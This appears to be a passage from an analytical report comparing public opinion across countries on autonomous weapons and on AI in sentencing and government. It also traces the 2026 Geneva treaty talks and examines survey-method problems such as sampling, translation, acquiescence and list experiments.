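Those earlier polls make the shared limit look much firmer. When Ipsos first asked about autonomous weapons in January 2017, 56% of respondents opposed their use in war and 24% did not. It repeated the question for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against such weapons. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of …* (2019) reports that 61% were opposed and 22% in favour in late 2018. Two years later, Ipsos asked 20,505 adults in 28 countries and again found an average of 61% opposed, with 21% in favour (*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021).

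The table shows twelve of the countries in both polls. The last column comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*, the campaign's own summary.

| Country | In favour, 2018 | Opposed, 2018 | Opposed, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 15% | 71% | 76% |
| Turkey | 12% | 78% | 73% |
| Germany | 14% | 72% | 68% |
| South Korea | 15% | 74% | 65% |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% | 62% |
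| Russia | 18% | 59% | 58% |
| Great Britain | 21% | 54% | 56% |
| United States | 24% | 52% | 55% |
| China | 32% | 60% | 53% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | 53% |
| France | 16% | 59% | 47% |
| India | 50% | 37% | 36% |

By the second poll, opponents outnumbered supporters in every country surveyed except India. Majorities opposed the weapons in China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the campaign described as the five countries most active in developing and testing weapons with less human control. Opposition in France fell short of a majority, largely because 30% of respondents were unsure.

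Opponents in different countries also tended to give the same reason. In 2018, Ipsos let them choose from a list of concerns, and at least half in every country chose the statement that machines should not be allowed to kill. The share was 67% in China, 70% in the United States and 66% in India, where opponents were a minority. Fewer opponents, 45% overall, chose technical failure. The opposition might therefore last even if the technology becomes more reliable, because better engineering can't answer the belief that a machine should never kill.

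India is the clearest exception to the shared limit. Support there was 50% in 2018 and 56% in 2020–21, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. However, each poll questioned only about 500 to 600 Indians, who were more urban, educated or affluent than the population, so neither can show what most Indians think. A weapons treaty would need India's consent to cover the main armies, so India's absence from the 2026 survey is a serious gap.

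Although the average was steady, opposition changed a lot in some countries between the two polls, rising by 16 points in Brazil and 12 in Israel and falling by 12 in France. Sampling error alone would rarely produce changes that large in Brazil and France, where Ipsos interviewed about a thousand people each time. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion on a weapon they had never thought about. The later poll also included people aged 65 to 74 in most countries, and opposition increases with age, so the two polls are not perfectly comparable.

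An October 2019 YouGov poll in ten European countries came closer to asking about a treaty. It asked whether respondents' own country should "work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports that 73% were in favour and 13% against. Respondents evidently supported a legal ban and not just a moral principle. But the question did not mention the possible drawbacks of a ban, such as a weaker defence if Russia or China refused to join. The poll also covered only Europeans, whose governments would be the easiest to persuade if publics do differ.

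### Why the newer survey looks milder

In the poll of 2020–21, 53% of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons. In 2026, the Chinese average for the autonomous defence system was almost one point above the middle of the scale. Opinion may have changed in those five years, during which ChatGPT was released, a full-scale war began in Ukraine and autonomous drones came into regular use in combat. But differences in question wording could explain much of the contrast.

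Ipsos first told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. It described these as "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", and contrasted them with existing drones, where humans select the targets. So before answering, respondents had heard that the weapons raised moral questions and that an alternative with a human in charge already existed. The 2026 description included neither point. It referred to defence instead of lethal weapons, and to enemy units instead of unspecified targets.

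The 2026 questionnaire provides a check on this explanation because it also included the statement that using "lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable". Average agreement was above the middle of the scale in all nine countries. In China it was 4.98, the same as the average rating of the autonomous defence system as appropriate. The same people leaned towards condemning lethal autonomous weapons and towards approving of a defence system that fits the definition of one. They gave both answers in the same questionnaire, so a change in opinion cannot explain the difference. A habit of agreeing with whatever statement is presented might explain part of it, and the possibility that this habit varies between countries is a problem for every comparison of this kind.

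A treaty could cover both kinds of weapon or only one, so neither wording is the correct one. A campaign for a ban could truthfully tell ministers that most people find autonomous weapons immoral, and a defence ministry could reply, also truthfully, that people accept an autonomous system that protects soldiers. The polls give the strongest support to a rule that bans autonomous attacks on people but allows defensive systems. They give much less support to a rule that a human must approve every shot, including those at incoming missiles, because respondents weren't asked about that.

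### Criminal sentences and community decisions

If publics share a limit on machines that kill, they may also share one on civil decisions with grave consequences. In its ninth Global Dialogue, held in 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people from 69 countries to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

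Most surveys don't show whether people reject decisions by AI because they expect it to make mistakes. This question ruled out that reason, and large majorities still refused. One explanation that participants voted on was that people should decide because "we humans are the ones affected", while the AI is not affected at all. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed, which is broad support but not necessarily a majority in each group. A limit based on this idea would remain as AI improved, at least if people react to real systems as they do to an imagined one.

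Only 3.7% of participants wanted an AI to decide community matters for them, while 36.6% in the same round thought AI could make better decisions than their elected representatives. The second result is consistent with the refusals because that question compared AI only with politicians. A person with a low opinion of politicians can believe that a machine would do better and still not want to be governed by it. Low opinions of politicians are common among the participants. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's summary of its 2025 rounds, reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. The 36.6% is therefore better evidence of disappointment with politicians than of a wish to replace them with AI.

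Participants mostly wanted help from AI. Asked how they would like community decisions handled, 49.7% chose an AI that explains the issues while they make the decision themselves. They also distinguished between letting AI prepare a decision and letting it determine the result. For example, 38.0% thought AI should look for common ground between people whenever that might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new policy or rules on the common ground it found.

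The limit was less firm for routine matters. A third of participants (33.0%) would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than attend a longer meeting in person. More than a quarter (26.6%) would let an AI represent their arguments, although only 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place. These minorities are large enough to matter for an agreement on public administration. Requiring human approval for prison sentences would match what most participants wanted, but many might consider the same requirement for parking permits a waste of time.

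Results from an earlier round hint that people can differ in how much trust they have and still want human control. In the sixth Global Dialogue, the Collective Intelligence Project found that Asian participants trusted AI companies more than their governments, while Europeans tended to favour public institutions. Participants from Africa and the Middle East had moderate trust in AI but strongly wanted human oversight. If that were true of whole populations, high trust in AI in Nigeria or Egypt would be weaker evidence that people there want fewer human checks.

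The Global Dialogues cannot establish that publics in different countries share the same limits. Participants in the ninth round came through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They were mostly young and urban and may well be more open to AI than their compatriots, which makes their refusal to let it sentence people notable. But the 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The sample is large enough to show that people in many parts of the world would keep AI from sentencing criminals, but far too small to show that most people in India, China or Egypt would.

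## The case that governments, not publics, settle the matter

If governments negotiate without regard to public opinion, it matters little for an agreement whether publics differ or share the same limits. The Geneva weapons talks are the main evidence for this third view. In November 2026, about 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and earlier polls had found most people opposed to such weapons. The talks still ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because Russia would not accept one and the United States did not want one.

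Much of the support for this view comes from the procedure of the talks, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that the other 127 support. A government that expects an advantage from autonomous weapons has a reason to use that veto, and probably few of its voters will ever hear that it did. If so, a diplomat can work out what an agreement can contain from the military plans of a few powerful states, without consulting the polls.

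### How the talks reached 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and a few have repeatedly stopped the rest from starting treaty negotiations. Amnesty International USA noted that Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States refused to support negotiations at the annual meeting in November 2018. After the Review Conference of December 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking a majority that wanted to start negotiations.

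In 2023 the parties took a more modest step, asking a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of "an instrument", without saying whether it would be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and kept revising it until September 2026.

One dispute concerned how to describe the human role. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a treaty to ensure "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of weapons, usually understood as selecting and attacking targets. By January 2026, the draft instead referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording lets the amount of control vary with the situation, so a warship's defences against missiles could run with less supervision than a drone over a city. A commander could also claim to have exercised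 judgement just by deciding to launch the weapon. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants in a January consultation wanted the draft to require that people always keep control of the critical functions.

Even so, the draft gained support quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft at the end of 2025 and 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the Convention, or 55% of its members. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in a high number, but it counts public statements and lists the states by name. It also counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument of some kind, almost the same as in April 2025, when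 *The Political Landscape* (2025) cited its figures of 129 in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided. So in 2026 many more governments became ready to negotiate, but hardly any new ones began to support a treaty.

These 76 states had supported drafts from before 4 September, the expert group's last day. That day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several safeguards, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). One was a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, which came close to requiring a human in the loop. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's summary of the same report, adds that the diplomats removed requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably and for their users to consider ethics. The two countries each brought around ten lawyers,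 and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

The Washington Post relied on documents and three unnamed sources, but a week later other governments publicly confirmed its main point at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. According to the meeting's automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

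The experts did agree to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argued that this leaves key questions open, such as whether it covers a sensor that merely could supply data to such a weapon. The agreed text also keeps the ideas of human judgment and control but, as Italy put it at the preparatory meeting, people can exercise them "directly or indirectly". A government could argue that setting a weapon's limits in advance is enough.

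### What the Review Conference decided

The Review Conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the experts' text. In October, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Guardian's report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes a plan to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and then present a draft protocol (an additional treaty under the Convention). Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

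Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposed mandate became weaker as the majority tried to win over Russia and the United States:

- Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
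- During the night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At around 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both parts of the 2:00 version. Its head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Negotiators in two-level bargaining often point to constraints at home, and in this case the constraint was the Russian government, not the public.

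Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but less partial sources support the outline of Løvold's account. Reuters reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Russia repeatedly took the floor on Friday with objections and small amendments. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Stanciuc also attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

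The parties now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), said the instrument "may not carry any legal obligations". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The mandate leaves a treaty possible, but Russia, the United States or any other party can still block it.

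### The reasons governments gave

The governments that resisted a treaty mostly argued that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, fully applies to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for further restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted the forms and methods of that control "left up to states to decide".

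The United States was more conciliatory in public. At the same meeting, it praised the experts' text and asked for a mandate of several years to work out how existing law applies. But Reuters reported that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a binding treaty because it considered existing law sufficient (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). It had formally approached at least six countries to win their support.

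Reuters named India, Turkey and Russia among the states that shared the American position. At the preparatory meeting, India asked for more time to deliberate, said that countries face different security situations, and warned against rules that would hold back research or stigmatise new technology. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that India, Russia and the United States were already arguing that existing law was sufficient.

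China's position is less clear. It said in September that it supported the continuous development of rules within the Convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. China showed more support for new rules than Russia did in its statement, but it committed itself to very little, since any party can declare a mandate unacceptable.

None of these four governments mentioned public opinion in its statement. They talked about existing law, security and technology, as one would expect if governments settle the matter by themselves. But diplomats rarely cite polls in a legal negotiation, so their silence is only weak evidence that opinion played no part.

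### Governments compared with their publics

The next table compares the share of people who opposed autonomous weapons in the 2020–21 Ipsos poll with what their governments wanted in 2026. The government positions come from the preparatory meeting and from the Reuters and Guardian reports.

| Country | Public opposed, 2020–21 | Government in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 73% | Shares the US preference for guidelines |
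| Germany | 68% | Called for a negotiating mandate |
| Brazil | 62% | Wanted a treaty within a year |
| Russia | 58% | Refused to negotiate |
| Great Britain | 56% | Did not join the call for a negotiating mandate |
| United States | 55% | Opposes binding rules |
| China | 53% | Supports developing rules by consensus |
| Israel | 53% | Opposes binding rules |
| France | 47% | Called for a negotiating mandate |
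| India | 36% | Shares the US preference for guidelines |

In this table, the governments whose publics most opposed the weapons were not the keenest on a treaty, which suggests that governments did not follow public opinion. Turkey's public was the most opposed, but its government preferred guidelines. France's government called for negotiations even though no majority of its public opposed the weapons. In Russia, the United States and Israel, governments resisted binding rules although most people opposed the weapons. India's government and public agreed, but the government's stated reasons did not depend on public opinion.

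American policy also moved faster than public opinion usually does. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the US position had hardened within six months. Tan reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's Biden-era directive on autonomous weapons, which contains safeguards similar to those deleted in Geneva. A change in the administration's priorities is a much simpler explanation for this than any change in American opinion.

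Military interest doesn't explain every government's position. AFP observed that countries with the technology are reluctant to accept restrictions, but France and Germany have large arms industries and still called for negotiations. France added that it could accept a weaker mandate if consensus required it. Something besides military capability must affect what such governments want, and public opinion is one possibility.

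### Testing the argument

The outcome in Geneva is a poor test of whether public opinion matters in general, because under consensus the result depends on the least willing government. Even if the German and Brazilian governments both wanted a treaty because their voters did, Russia's veto would have produced the same weak mandate. An American government that followed its public's 55% majority would also have needed Russia's consent. Public opinion did not decide the outcome, but it may have affected how many governments asked for a treaty.

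The mismatch in the table is also less direct than it looks, because Ipsos asked about the use of autonomous weapons in war, while the governments were deciding whether to negotiate binding law. A Russian or an American could dislike the weapons and still not want their country to give them up, especially if they expect rivals to cheat. The 2019 YouGov poll, which did ask about an international ban, covered none of the states that led the resistance.

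Governments that reject a treaty can also say they accept the limit their publics want on machine decisions. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people in all nine countries agreed that machines should not decide over life and death "without human control". Russia endorsed human control in September, and the United States praised the experts' paragraphs on control and human judgment. The governments objected to an international rule defining what that control requires. Their publics may well want such a rule, but their agreement with a general statement about human control doesn't show that they do.

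The poll is also nearly six years older than the conference. Americans and Chinese gave milder answers in 2026. Different wording explains part of the change, but the majorities against autonomous weapons may also have shrunk. If so, the two governments are closer to their publics than the table suggests.

Low salience, meaning that an issue matters less to voters than others do, is probably the most important qualification. In the Ipsos poll, 17% of respondents had no opinion on autonomous weapons, and the swings between polls suggest that many others had weak opinions. Such people are unlikely to change their vote over the issue, so a government can ignore them with almost no political risk. This is good evidence that weak opinion did not constrain governments, but it doesn't show that they would be equally free after, say, an autonomous weapon had killed many civilians on live television.

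### Opinion as a slow influence

Campaigners accept that governments have ignored the polls so far, but they expect public opinion to influence governments over time. When Ipsos published its 2018 results, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2019) said they showed rising public expectations that governments would act. Campaigners expect public disapproval to gradually become a norm. Some governments adopt it because their voters or parliaments care, others follow to avoid being seen as outliers, and eventually the weapons embarrass even states that never signed an agreement. Campaigners also make a legal argument from the Martens clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to the public conscience.

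Europe offers some evidence for this. When YouGov found broad support for a ban in ten European countries in 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that none of the ten governments was working for new international law. By 2026, at least five were. Belgium and Ireland were in a group of seven states that wanted a treaty within a year, Germany and Italy joined the call for a negotiating mandate, and Switzerland told the preparatory meeting that its objective was a legally binding instrument.

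This fits the campaigners' account, but between 2019 and 2026 armies also used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross appealed for binding rules. Either development could have persuaded European ministers without pressure from voters. Outside Europe, strong public opposition has not always changed government policy. In South Korea, large majorities opposed the weapons in both Ipsos polls, but in September 2026 the government was still asking for a mandate that every major state could accept, not for treaty negotiations. Turkey's government has not followed its public either.

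Governments may also influence public opinion. Brazil had formally proposed treaty negotiations by November 2019, but a majority of Brazilians opposed the weapons only in the later of the two Ipsos polls. Brazilians may have taken their view partly from their government, or from the same campaign that persuaded it. Agreement between a government and its public doesn't by itself show which influenced the other.

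Two remarks at the preparatory meeting suggest that the reluctant states take norms seriously. India warned against stigmatising new technology, which would make little sense if stigma had no effect on what armies can buy or use. Russia called it counterproductive to discuss autonomous weapons in any other forum. It may simply prefer the forum where it has a veto, but it would worry less about a treaty concluded elsewhere if that treaty could not affect states that did not join.

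After the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue to another forum. In a forum without a consensus rule, Russia could refuse to join a treaty but could not prevent one. Each government would then have to decide whether to sign, and voters in democracies could press for a specific decision. But the states with the most advanced weapons could stay out. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September that moving the talks could deepen the divisions between states.

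## Can answers from different countries be compared?

The view that publics differ widely holds only if the gaps between countries are real. Egyptians, Indians and Chinese people might look keener on AI only because pollsters reached an unusual part of the population, or because people there use answer scales differently. The view that publics share the same limits also needs comparable answers, because similar answers show a shared limit only if people in both countries understood the question in the same way. The view that governments settle the matter depends least on the figures being reliable.

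### People whom online surveys miss

Most of the surveys behind the first two views recruited people online, which matters most in countries where many people lack internet access. Suppose that in every country 70% of people with access would accept an AI doctor, compared with 40% of people without it. True support would be 68.5% in a country where 95% of people are online and 55% in one where only half are, but an online poll would show 70% in both and miss the difference. An online poll can also show a false difference, for example if internet users are an unusually rich and educated group in one country but not in the other. Pollsters often try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. This helps only partly, because elderly villagers who answer an online survey may have different views from those without internet access.

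India shows how selective such samples can be. For the Indian part of the AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 "affluent online consumers", all from NCCS A, the top category in a scheme that Indian market researchers use to classify households. In its 32-country results, Ipsos also cautioned that the Indian answers reflect a higher social class and a more urban outlook. India's high place in such rankings therefore reflects the views of well-off Indians, and the survey cannot show whether poorer Indians are more or less enthusiastic. Yankouskaya and colleagues balanced their 35 national samples by age, gender and region, but only among internet users.

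Telephone interviews can reach people whom online surveys miss. For the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, interviewers in most countries called randomly generated phone numbers. They reached about 1,000 people each in countries such as South Africa, Tunisia and Türkiye, including people without an internet connection. The American respondents, however, filled in a web questionnaire. Differences between Türkiye and the United States may therefore partly reflect the survey method, because people are often more agreeable when speaking to an interviewer than when answering alone.

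Samples can also differ in ways that are hard to interpret. In the nine-country military survey, *Beyond Killer Robots*, 31.9% of Spanish respondents had a master's degree or higher, compared with 6.4% of Chinese respondents. The Spanish share was more than twice that of any other country. Either the Spanish sample was unusually educated, or Spanish respondents counted older university degrees as equivalent to a master's. If they did count them that way, adjusting for education would treat people with similar schooling as if they had different levels of education.

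### Translated questions

Survey questions can change slightly in translation even when survey companies take care. Jungherr and colleagues wrote their military questionnaire in German. Translators at Ipsos translated it into English and then from English into the other languages, and linguists who had not worked on the translation reviewed the results. Even so, the Italian version said that AI suggests targets to attack during combat, rather than "attack options". Italians therefore rated a slightly different use from everyone else, one that closely resembles the use in the question about finding targets for air strikes.

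The Chinese version has two such changes. It omits "never" from "The use of military force is never justified", which makes the statement milder and easier to agree with. It also changes "strongly disagree" on the agreement scale to "strongly oppose". Someone who merely thinks a statement is wrong may hesitate to say they strongly oppose it, so fewer people could choose the lowest point on the scale.

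Even a perfectly translated statement can mean something different in another country if the thing it refers to works differently there. One of the four statements used to measure belief in AI's benefits was that AI helps parties communicate more successfully with voters. A British respondent probably thinks of parties competing in an election, but a Chinese respondent lives under a single ruling party and may mean something quite different by agreeing.

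Differences in familiarity with AI cause a similar problem. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes how questions were prepared for more than 140 countries in 2026. It notes that awareness and use of AI vary so much that a question that is clear in one country could confuse people in another. Translators often check their work by having a second person translate it back into the original language, as they did for the 35-country survey. This can catch a missing word, but it cannot show that people in one country take "an AI generated doctor" to mean a chatbot while people in another think of a hospital machine.

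### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use an answer scale, whatever the question. Some tend to agree with any statement, which researchers call acquiescence. Others prefer the ends of the scale or avoid them. If such habits are more common in one country than in another, the two countries' survey results will differ even where attitudes are the same.

The 35-country survey is vulnerable to acquiescence because all four of its statements were favourable to AI. A person who agrees with everything would appear willing to hand over all four roles. The close connection between people's answers on the four roles could therefore partly reflect a habit of agreeing, rather than a single underlying willingness.

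Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, is easier to spot when a questionnaire includes opposing statements. In the military survey, Taiwanese respondents agreed on average that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31 on the seven-point scale), but also that the use of military force is never justified (5.48). If people who agreed with one statement disagreed equally strongly with the other, the two averages would add up to 8. They add up to 10.8 in Taiwan and 8.7 in the United States. Acquiescence is one explanation, but the statements are not exact opposites. Taiwanese respondents worried about a Chinese invasion could have been condemning China's use of force while still wanting Taiwan to defend itself.

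The same kind of check suggests that acquiescence does not explain Chinese optimism about AI. If Chinese respondents were readier than British ones to agree, they should have agreed more with statements about both AI's benefits and its risks. They scored higher on benefits (5.24 against 4.37) but lower on risks (4.56 against 5.39). Chinese and Western respondents also rated conventional traffic cameras almost identically, which is further evidence against acquiescence. Acquiescence is harder to rule out in the AI Monitor, where Ipsos found that the same people often feel both excited and nervous about AI. But people can reasonably have mixed feelings about a powerful technology, so this pattern is not evidence that the survey is flawed.

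The military survey also shows signs of preferences for the ends or the middle of the scale. People's average ratings across the six uses varied less in China (standard deviation 0.90) than in the United Kingdom (1.46). Chinese respondents may really have agreed with one another more, or they may have avoided extreme answers. If they avoided extreme answers, counting only the strongest answers would underestimate Chinese support, but counting every favourable answer would not.

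### Self-censorship and list experiments

People living under an authoritarian government may hide views that could get them into trouble. A contributor to China Leadership Monitor who reviewed what Chinese survey data can show had never heard of anyone being punished for a survey answer. But respondents may not know this, and some may soften their answers, exaggerate their approval or refuse to take part.

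A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive view without admitting to it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the averages are 1.6 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers cannot tell whether a particular person in the second group agrees with it, unless that person agrees with all the statements or none. Comparing the estimated share with the share who agree when asked directly shows how much people conceal.

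In China, people's answers can depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that more than 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Direct questions overstated support by up to 28.5 percentage points, according to a summary by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Only 8% said directly that fear of repression kept them from protesting, compared with about 40% in the list experiment. Even the lower figures for support may be too high, because some people worry about surveillance however they are asked.

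Other list experiments found less concealment. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* describes four in a web survey, which found that people overstated their support by 16 to 22 points. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, cites a 2013 experiment in which Wenfang Tang found that trust in the national government was only 4 points lower than in direct answers. Nicholson and Huang, in *Making the List*, confirmed that people overstate their trust in the central government, but also that a majority does trust it. So concealment can inflate a Chinese survey figure considerably without changing which side has the majority.

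These experiments were about the regime, and people may have much less reason to hide their opinion of an AI doctor. They are more likely to hide disapproval of the army's use of AI, since criticizing it could sound like criticizing the army. A high rate of "don't know" answers is one sign that a question is sensitive. In the military survey, China had the lowest share of people who chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, so that sign was absent. But the test is weak, because a nervous respondent can also give an approving answer. Self-censorship is a particular concern for online polls because it was most common in the web survey among wealthy, urban and younger people, whom online panels reach most easily.

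### Measurement invariance in three steps

If a survey measures an attitude with several questions, statisticians can test whether those questions work the same way in every country. They assume that each answer depends on the underlying attitude as follows:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + random error

The loading is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude. The intercept is the answer that a person with an attitude of zero would give on average. Measurement invariance has three levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

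- Same structure: the same questions belong together in every country. Trust in major powers is an example of how this can go wrong. In France, people's trust in the United States, China and Russia formed a fairly consistent scale, with a reliability of 0.78 out of 1. In China the reliability was 0.30, because people there trusted their own country greatly and the United States little. A single score for "trust in major powers" means little in China.
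- Same loadings: a given difference in attitude changes the answers by the same amount everywhere. Researchers need this to compare relationships, such as how strongly optimism about AI predicts support for military AI.
- Same intercepts: people with the same attitude give the same answer on average, whichever country they live in. Researchers need this to compare national averages.

National averages can be compared only if the intercepts are equal. Suppose two publics have identical attitudes, but the word for "appropriate" is milder in one language, so its speakers answer half a point higher. The loadings can still be equal, and optimism can predict support equally well in both countries. But a reader comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that the public with the higher score is more supportive.

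Jungherr and colleagues ran these tests on their six military uses. They measured each model's fit to the data on an index where 1 is perfect, and treated a drop of more than 0.010 as meaningful. When they combined all six uses into one score, requiring equal loadings lowered the fit by only 0.002, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another 0.015, so the combined score failed the test needed for comparing averages. When they scored lethal and non-lethal uses separately, requiring equal loadings lowered the fit by 0.001 and requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another 0.009, so equal intercepts narrowly held. They describe this as approximate and advise caution in comparing national averages.

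The combined score may have failed because publics disagree about lethal force, rather than because people misunderstood the questions. Europeans rated lethal uses much lower than non-lethal ones, while Chinese and Taiwanese respondents distinguished less between them. A Finn will therefore probably rate lethal uses lower than a Taiwanese person with the same overall support for military AI. With a single score, this real difference in opinion shows up as a difference in intercepts, so it would be a mistake to discard the comparison as an artifact.

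Passing the test does not guarantee that answers are comparable either. If respondents in one country rate all the uses half a point too high out of habit, the results look the same as a more favourable attitude, because the test detects only distortions that affect some questions more than others. It also requires several questions about the same attitude, so researchers cannot use it on a poll that asks a single question.

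### The IE University polls

Single questions are common in polls about AI in politics, and a series by IE University in Spain shows how much depends on their wording. The university's Center for the Governance of Change asked about AI and national government in three successive years:

| Year | Proposal | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI makes important decisions about running the country | 25% in favour | not surveyed | not surveyed |
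| 2020 | "Digital avatars" read people's emails and browsing history, work out their views and vote for them in parliament | 23% excited | 21% excited | 61% excited |
| 2021 | Fewer members of parliament, with their seats going to an AI that uses people's data to "maximise" their interests | 51% in favour | 40% in favour | 75% in favour |

The questions in the table describe three different proposals, so the results can't be read as European support for government by AI doubling in two years. The question in the Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2019* did not mention politicians, although IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, presented the result as a preference for AI over politicians. The center's *European Tech Insights 2020* asked whether respondents were excited or worried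 about avatars that would read people's private messages. The question in its *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part II)* said that the AI would serve the respondent's interests. It also combined giving power to an AI with having fewer politicians, so someone who only wanted a smaller parliament had a reason to say yes.

The change in wording went together with a reversal in the order of countries. Six European countries were in both the 2019 and the 2021 poll:

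| Country | In favour, 2019 | In favour, 2021 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | +1 |
| Germany | 31% | 46% | +15 |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% | 0 |
| Italy | 28% | 59% | +31 |
| Spain | 26% | 66% | +40 |
| France | 25% | 52% | +27 |

The Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom had the highest support of the eight countries in 2019 and the lowest of the nine European countries in 2021. British and Dutch support barely changed and German support rose, while support in Italy, Spain and France rose far more. NBC Washington reported that Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers behind the 2021 poll, attributed its results to a long decline in people's belief in democracy. If he is right, the 2021 question may have measured frustration with politicians at least as much as confidence in AI, and that frustration may have been greater in southern Europe.

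The samples were small, but chance cannot explain changes as large as Spain's. The 2019 poll included 2,576 adults in eight countries, aiming for 300 in each. The researchers gave a margin of error of 3%, but for a random sample of 300 it is nearly 6 points. The 2021 poll included 2,769 adults in 11 countries, about 250 in each, for a margin of just over 6 points. Between the two polls, the centre also switched from a SurveyMonkey panel to panels run by the company Netquest, and the pandemic began. Either could have contributed to the reversal, so wording is the most obvious explanation but is not proven.

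The Chinese lead over Europe and the United States was much more stable, at 38 and 40 points in 2020 and 24 and 35 points in 2021. It also appeared when respondents had to choose between a human and an AI, where a habit of agreeing makes no difference. Asked who should decide on their mortgage, 49% of Chinese respondents chose the AI, compared with 25% of Europeans and 27% of Americans.

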